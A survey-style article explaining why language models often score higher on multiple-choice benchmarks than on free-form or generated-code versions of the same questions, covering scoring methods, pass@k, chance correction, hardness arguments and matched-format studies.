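# Why language models can score higher on multiple-choice questions than on generated code or text, and what this means for reading benchmarks

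## The two formats and how answers are scored

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks use one of two formats. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives each question with a list of options and must pick the correct one (or, in some tests, several). In a free-form test, it receives only the question and must write an answer, which might be a number, a sentence or a computer program. A model often scores differently in the two formats, even on the same questions. The multiple-choice score is usually higher, though in programming it can be lower.

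Researchers call multiple-choice testing discriminative evaluation, because the model only has to tell a right answer from wrong ones. They call free-form testing generative evaluation. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define both formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A(Q) be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. In generative evaluation, the model receives Q and writes a response R, which is correct if it belongs to A(Q). Checking this can be hard, because there are usually many ways to word a correct answer and A(Q) can be enormous. In discriminative evaluation, the model receives Q, one correct answer a, and some wrong answers, called distractors. Its response is correct only if it equals a, so the grader has one value to check.

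Here is a small programming question as a multiple-choice item:

Which Python expression gives the sum of the odd numbers in the list `nums`?

- A. `sum(nums) % 2`
- B. `sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 1)`
- C. `sum(n % 2 for n in nums)`
- D. `sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)`

In Python, `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing n by 2, so it is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. The answer is B, which adds up the odd numbers and gives 13 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. Option D adds up the even numbers, C counts the odd numbers without adding them, and A only shows whether the total is odd.

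### Picking from the options

In the most familiar method, the model receives the question and all four options, usually followed by "Answer:". It must then output a letter, and only B counts as correct.

An evaluator can find out which letter the model picked in two ways. The first uses the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after "Answer:" and takes the highest. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) scored its benchmark, MMLU, this way. MMLU covers 57 subjects with four options per question, and many later tests followed its design. The second way is to let the model write freely and then extract the letter from its text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools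 for this: search patterns for phrases like "the answer is", and a second language model trained to find the intended choice. Extraction can misread a correct pick, but it is necessary when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the first token is then no longer the answer.

Either way, the score is accuracy, the share of items for which the chosen letter matches the key. Random guessing has an expected accuracy, called the chance level, of 25% with four options and one correct answer, and 10% with ten. A model that knows no Python should therefore still get about a quarter of items like this one right. If it tends to prefer a certain letter or place in the list (position bias), it may score higher or lower, depending on where the correct answers are.

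Picking a letter also requires the model to keep track of which letter belongs to which expression, a small skill unrelated to Python. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call this symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. The older method they argue against doesn't require it.

That older method is cloze scoring. The model receives the question and "Answer:", but no options, so it can't compare the four expressions. The evaluator then appends the text of each option in turn and computes its probability under the model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The evaluator splits the option into tokens, looks up the probability of each token given everything before it, and adds the logarithms of those probabilities. The option with the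 highest total counts as the model's answer, although the model doesn't write anything. In this example, the model is correct if the text of B has the highest total.

The raw total favors short options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Here that gives A, the shortest option, an advantage. The usual correction is to divide the total by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. Another is to subtract the total that the same text gets without the question, which leaves only what the question contributed. The choice of correction can change which option wins. Robinson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that cloze scoring mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is in general. An expression that programmers write often may get a high probability whatever the question is.

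Cloze scoring also takes more compute. A question with n options requires n passes through the model, or 2n with the subtraction, while picking a letter requires one. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloze scoring cannot properly handle an option like "none of the above", because the probability of that phrase gives no information about the other options.

Probability scoring is still used because it suits models that have only learned to continue text. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators mostly use it for models at the pretraining stage, which lack a question-and-answer format, and compare written answers once further training has added that format. In a hybrid method, the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores their full text. In cloze scoring, the model receives no options, as in a free-form test, but its answer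 can only be one of the four, so the chance level is still 25%.

### Writing the answer

Without the options, the model must write its own Python expression for the sum of the odd numbers in `nums`, and scoring it requires a rule for what counts as correct. The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts only the text of a reference answer, here the expression in option B. Exact match would reject `sum(n for n in nums if n % 2)` and `sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2, nums))`, although both are also right.

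The same content can be written in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluating language models.

Many evaluators now use language models as graders, in two ways. In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is equivalent to the reference. An LLM judge receives only the question and the response, so it has to work out for itself whether the response is correct. Some of the literature calls both methods "LLM-as-a-judge". Chandak and colleagues argue that they should be kept separate because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. They also describe an exception, in which the task is to draw any network of points and lines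 that contains a loop. Checking for a loop is easy, but deciding whether the drawing has the same structure as a reference drawing can be very hard, and a different network with a loop would be just as correct.

Code avoids these problems because an evaluator can run it. The evaluator gives the model the first line of a function, `def sum_odd(nums):`, and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The evaluator then runs the function on test inputs. The list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 13, while the list 2, 4 and an empty list should both give 0. The function counts as correct if it passes every test, however it is worded.

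In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known benchmark of this type, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They argue that comparing a program's text with a reference solution cannot work because so many different programs do the same thing. Text comparison can fail just as badly by giving a high score to a wrong program that closely resembles a correct one, as with options B and D above, which differ by a single character.

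The standard score for such tests is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. Since a model's output can vary from run to run, one attempt per task gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts per task (200 in their case), count the c attempts that pass, and estimate the more general pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes:

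pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n all fail. With k = 1, the expression reduces to c/n. If 60 of 200 attempts at `sum_odd` pass, that task contributes 0.3 to pass@1. The score never falls as k increases, because one success among the k attempts is enough. Pass@1 is therefore the natural score to compare with a multiple-choice score, since the model gets one try in both.

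Code can pass the tests and still be wrong. A function that counts the odd numbers, like option C, gives the right result for the empty list and for the list 2, 4, so only the list 5, 8, 7, 1 exposes the error. HumanEval relies on a handful of manual tests per problem, according to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023).

### Why multiple choice became the usual format

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which was meant to measure reading comprehension efficiently. The US Army adopted the format for intelligence tests in 1917. Hand marking limited how many tests could be scored until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on marking machines. Kelly later warned that standardised tests of this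 kind reduce learning to finding shortcuts (recounted in Chandak et al.).

Language-model researchers adopted multiple choice for much the same reasons as schools and the army. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the view that evaluation should focus on generated text, but explain that they chose multiple choice because generated text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. Once the evaluator knows which letter the model chose, scoring the answer requires no judgment.

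Multiple-choice scoring can also be very fast. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, timed one model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Written answers took seven hours, and a four-option version took 13 minutes on the same machine. The multiple-choice version is faster because the scorer reads the answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters, without generating any text. This advantage largely disappears if the model writes out its reasoning before it picks.

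Developers also use multiple choice to check whether training is going well for small models and for models early in their training. Gu and colleagues note that coding, maths and other generative tasks tend to give little useful signal for such models.

Multiple-choice tests are therefore common. Balepur and colleagues found that they make up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) still call the format a de facto standard.

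Code is the main exception, because a computer can run it. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used test cases to judge programs two years before HumanEval. Its task was to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program, into working code. Chen and colleagues point out that human developers also judge code by tests. But somebody has to write the tests, and running a program of unknown behaviour is a security risk, so Chen and colleagues had to build a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a bad program can do no harm. Mathematics is a partial exception, since software can often check whether two expressions are equal.

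Tests also cannot measure everything a programmer knows. If a question is about a principle of software design, there is no code to run. Partly for this reason, Manh, Chau and colleagues (2024) went back to multiple choice for code in *CodeMMLU*, which has nearly 20,000 items. They argue that relying on test cases limits the number and variety of questions in a benchmark.

### What a comparison between formats holds fixed

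Code benchmarks use both formats, but the difference between any given multiple-choice score and any given pass@1 score is usually not an effect of format, or at least nobody can tell whether it is.

A matched comparison gives the same model the same questions in both formats, such as the question about odd numbers with and without its four options, so the subject and the difficulty of the underlying problem stay the same. Some multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is true of Python lists?" would have no definite answer, so Chandak and colleagues keep only questions that are specific enough to stand alone and have a single correct answer. Converting an open-ended question to multiple choice requires distractors. Manh and colleagues converted HumanEval problems by having language models write plausible wrong solutions, then ran those solutions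 to check that they failed at least some of the tests.

Other comparisons use different questions on the same subject, such as MMLU's computer science questions and HumanEval's programming problems. If a model gets 80% on the MMLU questions and a pass@1 of 60% on HumanEval, the multiple-choice questions may just be easier. They also have a chance level of 25%, compared with practically zero for writing a function.

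The most misleading comparisons are between scores for different skills, such as knowing about code, working out what a piece of code does and writing code. For this reason, CodeMMLU separates its questions about programming knowledge, many of them on the syntax of particular languages, from its tests of coding skill. PythonIO, which Zhang and colleagues made from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, is a subtler case. Whole programs would have made very long and unnatural options, so they instead give the model a program and an input and ask it to pick the output. In the running example, that would mean asking what `sum(n % 2 for n in nums)` returns for 5, 8, 7, 1, which is 3. A model could trace that correctly and still be unable to write `sum_odd`. Zhang and colleagues say that PythonIO measures a different capability and that its scores are not directly comparable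 with those on the original benchmarks, even though the shared material makes them look comparable.

Only a matched comparison, which uses the same questions in both formats, isolates the effect of format. The format gap is the multiple-choice score minus the free-form score on those questions. A model that picks the correct option on 70% of the questions and writes a correct answer to 50% has a format gap of 20 percentage points.

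Even then, the gap could have several causes. Suppose a model correctly picks B, but gets no credit for the expression it writes when the options are removed. It may be better at recognising correct code than at composing it, which Balepur and colleagues argue are separate skills. Or the options may have helped by allowing a lucky guess, showing roughly what the answer looks like, and letting the model test four candidates on a short list of numbers when it might not have come up with any of them. Or the model may have written `sum(filter(lambda n: n % 2, nums))`, which is correct, but the grader accepted only a different string. A pair of scores can't show how much of a format gap comes from ability, how much from the options and how much from the scoring, so researchers have to vary the options, the questions and the grading separately.

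## Why choosing an answer can be easier than producing one

Anyone who can check an answer can also pick the correct one from a list, but the reverse isn't true. Chandak and colleagues build a formal argument on this asymmetry, using three imagined solvers that never make a mistake. The discriminator picks from the options, and the generator answers from the question alone. The verifier receives a question and a single response, and outputs 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't.

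Task X is at least as hard as task Y if a solver for X can also do Y.

Verification is strictly harder than discrimination. A verifier can choose among the four expressions for the sum of the odd numbers by checking them in turn and picking the one that gets a 1. It needs at most three checks, because if A, B and C all fail, D must be correct. A discriminator can't replace a verifier, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. If it receives only `sum(nums) % 2` and `sum(n % 2 for n in nums)`, it still picks one, even though both are wrong.

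Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer, such as 13 for the sum of the odd numbers in 5, 8, 7, 1. A model that can produce this answer can also verify any response by comparing it with its own, although it must recognise equivalent forms if the answer can be written in several ways. Generating the answer is therefore at least as hard as verifying it.

A verifier, on the other hand, can produce an answer only by trying candidates until one passes, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^141 possible answers of 30 tokens. Some problems allow a much faster search. But Chandak and colleagues conclude that generation is computationally harder than verification if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. A multiple-choice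 question removes the search by giving the model a handful of candidates to compare.

### When many answers are correct

Generation gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, since a model has to find only one of them. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit, though its exact edge may be hard to draw. If a tenth of all possible responses are correct, a solver that picks responses at random and verifies each one needs ten tries on average.

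Verification may get harder at the same time. For example, it's easy to produce two networks with different structures, because any two with different numbers of connections will do. But verifying that an arbitrary pair has different structures requires solving the hard comparison problem mentioned earlier. A large number of correct answers doesn't always make verification hard, though. "Name an odd number" has infinitely many correct answers, and checking one only requires dividing by two.

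Infinitely many programs add up the odd numbers in a list, so a model that has written a correct one may still be unable to tell whether another is correct. The two may look nothing alike, and no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way. Correct programs are a tiny share of all strings of the same length, so random sampling would almost never find one. But a model that has learned from many functions like `sum_odd` may write a familiar solution directly, whereas on a multiple-choice item it must judge four pieces of unfamiliar code, usually without running them. The formal argument therefore leaves open which format should be easier for code.

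### Guessing

Unlike an ideal solver, a real model sometimes has to guess, and a guess is more likely to be right when the question lists possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a test marks every response as either right or wrong, "I don't know" is never the best response, because it is certain to score zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the question offers four dates to choose from, the chance is 1 in 4.

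Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is:

observed score = p + (1 − p)/k

If a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions (p = 0.60) and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score with four options per question is 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. With ten options, it is 0.64. If the model can always rule out all but one of the wrong options on the questions it doesn't know, its expected score is 0.80, regardless of the number of options.

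Solving the formula for p gives the chance-corrected score:

chance-corrected score = (observed score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A chance-corrected score subtracts the accuracy expected from random guessing, then divides by the highest value that difference can take, so random picking scores 0 and perfect picking scores 1. With four options, an observed accuracy of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60, which is the share of questions the model knew if it guessed at random on the rest.

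The correction for guessing assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random among all the options, so the corrected score is too high when the model can rule out some of them. A model that identifies the right answer to 60% of the questions on a four-option test, and guesses between two options on the rest, scores 0.80 on average. The correction lowers this to 0.73 instead of 0.60.

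Tempting wrong answers can make a model score lower than it would by guessing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as a writer from 1831 to 1930 would have done. Under cloze scoring, models with mostly modern training text sometimes scored below chance because they assigned higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to authentic ones. A chance-corrected score would be negative in those cases.

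Position bias makes the correction for guessing inaccurate only when the correct answers are unevenly spread across the answer positions. If each of four positions is correct equally often, a model that always guesses C still gets a quarter of its guesses right.

Luck also varies from test to test. On 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 60 answers guesses the other 40 and gets 10 of those right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Scores from 65 to 75 would be unsurprising, and correcting for chance widens this spread by a third. More importantly, the correction removes only luck, not any other help the model got from the options, so a chance-corrected score of 0.60 doesn't imply that the model would write correct answers to 60% of the questions.

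### What the options provide besides luck

Options show what kind of answer a question requires. Chandak and colleagues found that many questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, don't make this clear without the options. One question asks which typical components of eukaryotic cells (such as animal and plant cells) are missing from bacteria. "The nucleus" would be a reasonable reply, but the reference answer lists six components, including mitochondria and the Golgi apparatus. The options show that the answer should be a list, and roughly how detailed it should be.

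Options can also let a model work backwards. To solve x³ + x = 30 from scratch, it needs a method for finding x. If the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can substitute each one and stop at 3, since 27 + 3 = 30. The model can use its skill as a verifier to act as a discriminator, and it needs less of that skill than a true verifier would, because it only has to judge that 3 fits better than the other options, even if it isn't sure that 3 is correct.

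Finally, a list of options can expose a mistake. Another MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K, which is the entropy gained by the gas alone. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is 0. None of the ten options is 2.89 or close to it, so a model that made this mistake in the multiple-choice version would have a reason to check its work. Chandak and colleagues found that all the models they tested typically solve the problem first, and if their result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one.

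How much the answer options help depends on the distractors (the incorrect options). If 2.89 J/K had been an option in the entropy question, the list would have made that wrong result seem correct instead of revealing the error.

### Why long answers are fragile

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program can go wrong in many places. Suppose writing a function takes 30 decisions, such as which comparison to use or where a loop should stop. If each decision has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. It would be about 74% at 99% per decision, and about 13% with 100 decisions at 98%.

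These figures are only illustrative. Real decisions aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the task will get several of them wrong together. There may also be more than one acceptable choice at each step, and a model that reasons before answering can go back and correct itself. But more decisions still mean more chances to fail on tests like HumanEval, where one wrong comparison can make the whole function fail and a nearly correct program gets no credit. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) offers a similar explanation for factual questions. Checking a fact usually means choosing between a few tokens, like "True" and "False", while stating it requires a sequence of choices from the whole vocabulary, and each step adds to the difficulty.

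Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, not to writing word by word in itself. They note that any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a series of next-word probabilities, and that people also speak one word at a time. Length can also lead to errors on multiple-choice questions if the model writes a page of reasoning before it picks a letter, though the options may then help it catch a mistake.

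### A lower bound on generation errors

Kalai and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the two abilities in models that can make mistakes. It concerns base models, which have been through pretraining on a large body of text but no further training. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training data contain no errors. They then use the model as a classifier, by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The test for this classifier is half valid texts from the training distribution and half errors drawn uniformly at random. The theorem is:

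generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, generation error is the probability that the model produces a text from E. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a share q of the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them with a total probability of at least q. Now suppose the classifier rejects a share r of the valid texts. Texts below the threshold then make up a share r of the training distribution, so the model generates such texts with a probability within δ of r. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can come from valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must come from errors. Generation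 error is therefore at least q + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The factor of 2 appears because classification error is the average of q and r.

If the last two terms are negligible and the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the model must generate errors at least 40% of the time. Birthdays fit the theorem well because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny.

The factor of 2 accounts for lucky guesses, since random guessing gets half of yes-or-no classifications right but almost never generates a correct answer. Apart from the theorem's two small terms, a base model's generation accuracy can't exceed its chance-corrected classification score. For example, a classifier with a 20% error rate has a chance-corrected score of (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60, so generation accuracy can be at most 60%.

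A second theorem covers questions with exactly one correct answer among C possible responses. For these questions, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error that any model of the same type could achieve. With four options, the factor is 1.5, so if no such model can classify better than a coin toss, the error rate is at least 75%, the same as picking at random.

Neither theorem directly predicts a score gap between formats. The classifier applies a threshold to the model's probabilities instead of having the model answer a question, and its wrong examples are random, whereas test authors choose distractors to be tempting. The first theorem's bound can also be weak when there are many correct answers. In the version with prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. For programming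 tasks, that ratio could be large enough to leave no useful bound.

The theorem also puts little constraint on the models that most people use. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues state that errors are inevitable only for base models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that models trained further for reliability should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

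### Whether real models follow the argument

The hardness argument is about solvers that never fail. It shows that a perfect verifier could always tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but a real model that can write a correct answer may still fail to use that ability when it picks from a list.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models often beat people at producing answers but do worse than people at choosing them. They argued that people usually have to understand something before they can produce expert work, whereas models learn to reproduce expert work directly and may not understand it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense questions. Crowdworkers judged whether the written answers were correct, and models and people were also asked to pick the correct answer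 from a set. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them, and both models did so on 7.

GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was correct 100% of the time when they were far off the topic and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate.

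West and colleagues suggest that training is part of the reason, since it rewards models for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where that helps. But their hypothesis is that a model picks answers less well than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model picks better than it writes. Their image models were worse than people at picking the right image, yet still better at picking than at generating. In the two language tasks, any acceptable reply counted as correct in writing but only one option counted in picking, even though a line of dialogue can have many good continuations. The formal argument allows generation to be easier under those conditions.

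Early follow-up work also found little advantage for choosing. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, a 2024 paper, compared how well models generated answers with how well they chose among their own answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the models weren't reliably better at choosing. The strongest ones, such as GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B, were slightly better at choosing on nearly all tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. However, choosing among its own answers is harder for a model than answering a normal multiple-choice question, because the set may not contain a correct answer and the wrong ones are mistakes the model is prone to making.

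Underwood and colleagues got a different result with newer models. They took answers that had scored below 0.5 on their historical test and showed each one to the model that wrote it, next to a genuine answer from the period. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rejected their own answers 71% to 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the range corrected for chance is 42% to 68%. Underwood and colleagues note the conflict with West and colleagues and suggest either that historical imitation is unusually hard to produce and easy to criticise, or that reasoning models have changed how the two abilities compare. The models may also have rejected some of their answers for sounding modern, without judging the content.

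Davidson and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. For a while, they could verify facts well above chance but almost never state them, though this gap usually shrank with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

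The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of 84%, or 68% after correcting for chance. So guessing alone doesn't explain the difference, although the result depends on how plausible the incorrect scores were. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve how often models stated facts correctly, which makes sense if the difficulty is recall.

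Chandak and colleagues also tested real models on their three tasks, using MMLU-Pro and a set of competition maths problems. Discrimination was clearly the easiest, but verification and generation scores were close together, and smaller models were worse at verification. Part of the drop from discrimination to verification is due to strict scoring: a model got credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. If a model had a 95% chance of judging each of ten options correctly, and its judgments were independent, it would get credit on only about 60% of questions. Picking from the full list is easier because a model can rate several options as plausible and still choose the right one.

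## The same questions asked with and without options

Most matched comparisons start from an existing multiple-choice test and remove the options, which takes less work than writing good distractors. Myrzakhan and colleagues did this in 2024 for their Open-LLM-Leaderboard, which is separate from the similarly named Open LLM Leaderboard. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that every model in their comparison did worse without the options, with accuracy falling by about 25 percentage points on average. Later studies of knowledge and reasoning have found gaps from under 10 points to more than 20. On a few tests, models do better without the options.

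### Removing the options

When a question depends on its options, a model that knows the subject may still fail without them, which inflates the gap between formats. Gringras tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 50 MMLU questions in both formats, and they scored 8.8 points higher with options. Three of the questions referred to their options. Removing those three questions reduced the gap to 6.0 points, so 6% of the questions had produced about a third of the original gap.

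Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions more strictly. They first had a language model, DeepSeek V3, rate how well each of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions could stand alone, on a scale from 1 to 10, using a scoring method from Myrzakhan and colleagues. About 5,500 questions scored at least 8. They sampled 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each question could stand alone and had only one correct answer. Both approved 493. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, they skipped the automatic step and kept 126.

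*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) kept far more questions, turning 447 from the larger GPQA set into short-answer questions after only minor filtering.

Strict filtering should make the gap smaller than on the full benchmark, because it removes the questions on which a free-form answer is most likely to fail for lack of information. It also favours short answers, which are easier to write and mark. But it could also make the gap larger, because it excludes questions with several correct answers, which can be easier in free form. In MMLU-Pro, the filter removed many law, psychology and history questions, so the results lean towards technical subjects with numerical answers.

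Open-ended questions can also be converted to multiple choice by adding options. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* used Claude Opus 4 to write wrong options for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding implausible wrong options can widen the gap between scores with and without options.

### Maths, science and general knowledge

The clearest result comes from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers are numbers or formulas. Software can mark these, which leaves little room for ambiguous questions or careless graders. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the hardest level and compared its written answers with its picks on a multiple-choice version made by Zhang and colleagues. The model wrote a correct answer to about 52% of the problems. The agreement statistics in the paper imply that it scored roughly 76% on the multiple-choice version,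 about 24 points higher. When the model got a problem right in only one format, that format was multiple choice 85% of the time.

On the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions, 17 models scored more than 20 points lower under answer matching than with options, and the best answer-matching score was only 60%. On MMLU-Pro, even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters look close to the ceiling when given options, but a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters got only around 60% when it had to write the answer.

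DeepSeek V3 picked the right option on one MMLU-Pro question but gave a wrong answer without the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect it may have spotted the odd one out in the list. But options don't always help. In the multiple-choice version of the nitrogen question described earlier, Gemma 3 27B repeated its mistake, arrived at 2.88 J/K, and picked 3.2 J/K as the closest option instead of reconsidering.

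*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) repeated the GPQA-Diamond comparison with newer models. For the 11 models that answered in both formats, the average score fell from 66% with options to 51% without, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Random guessing could account for much of the average gap. Correcting for chance lowers the average score with options to 55%, 4 points above the average without options. It lowers the best score with options to 88%, 11 points above the best score without them.

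Chen didn't filter out questions that depend on their options, and Chandak and colleagues had rejected 72 of the 198 questions in this benchmark. Chen's 15-point gap therefore probably includes some failures on questions that can't be answered fairly without their options. Chandak and colleagues found a larger gap after filtering, but the two studies used different models and graders, so this doesn't mean that filtering widens the gap.

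Stricter grading also widens the gap by lowering free-form scores. Chen used five language models for answer matching and took a majority vote, counting ties as wrong. Under this rule, all 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions for which every model had a graded response. The models all failed only 3 questions if one favourable vote was enough, and 19 if the vote had to be unanimous. With options, at least one model answered almost every question correctly, but this is weak evidence of knowledge. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is only 0.6%.

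Gringras found a smaller gap on MMLU. The 8.8 points mentioned above came from single calls to each model. Gringras also tried a set-up that combined the answers from three calls. Over both set-ups, the models scored 85.4% with options and 76.2% without, a gap of 9.2 points. Each of the five models had a gap of between 7 and 11 points. Correcting for chance roughly halves the overall gap, to about 4 points.

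Other 2026 studies of frontier models also found higher scores with options. News chatbots scored 86.9% with options and about 71% without on 850 paired items, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). On *ORQA* (2026), a set of 480 questions about professional work, three frontier models scored 78% to 80% with options and 71% to 73% without. But the paper reports that the top models missed over a third of the questions in its closed-book multiple-choice test, so it isn't clear that the 78% to 80% scores come from the same conditions as its main results.

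*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a much larger drop. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right when it matched texts to a list of the three authors' ages. When it had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without the list, it came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 17% of the time, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 never did. However, the list makes the task different, because a model that knows the other two ages only has to decide which text sounds youngest. The result is also based on a single teenager's writing.

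Some reported drops can't be attributed to format alone. Scores on *LABBench2* (2026), a biology benchmark, are 26 to 46 points lower than on its predecessor. The new version asks for written answers, but it also has harder tasks, some of which require the model to find information or work with files.

### Tests on which options lower the score

Gringras gave the same five models matched questions from four other tests. Software extracted the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and a language model graded the written answers, so the score differences reflect the scoring method as well as the question format.

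| Test | Items | With options | Without options | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | +9.2 |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | +1.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | −4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | −5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | −19.6 |

The questions in the factual recall test are about AI systems, for example whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. The gap between the two formats isn't statistically significant, but with only ten items, the 95% interval runs from 15 points in favour of free-form answers to 16 points in favour of options. That is too wide to rule out a gap as large as MMLU's. The questions are also a poor test of format, because a yes-or-no question still gives the model two answers to choose from when the listed options are removed.

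BBQ asks about people in short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the right response is then to say so. On the 28 questions whose passages do contain the answer, models scored 99.3% without options and 91.1% with them, a larger difference than on the test as a whole. This suggests that models don't do better without options just because vague replies can pass as correct when the answer is missing.

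The sycophancy test measures whether a model resists agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed. Gringras suggests that the multiple-choice version may be harder because it shows the model the agreeable answer, which the free-form version doesn't. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, so removing them may also make a model less likely to choose a misconception, though the experiment didn't test this. The effect of removing options also varies widely between models. On the sycophancy test, Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher without options, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher.

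An option can also help by showing that it's acceptable to decline to answer. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave two Qwen3-Omni models corrupted images, sound and text. On the most corrupted inputs, where the right response was to decline, the models scored 57% to 72% with a list of options that included declining, and 8% to 22% without the list.

### Disagreement in both directions

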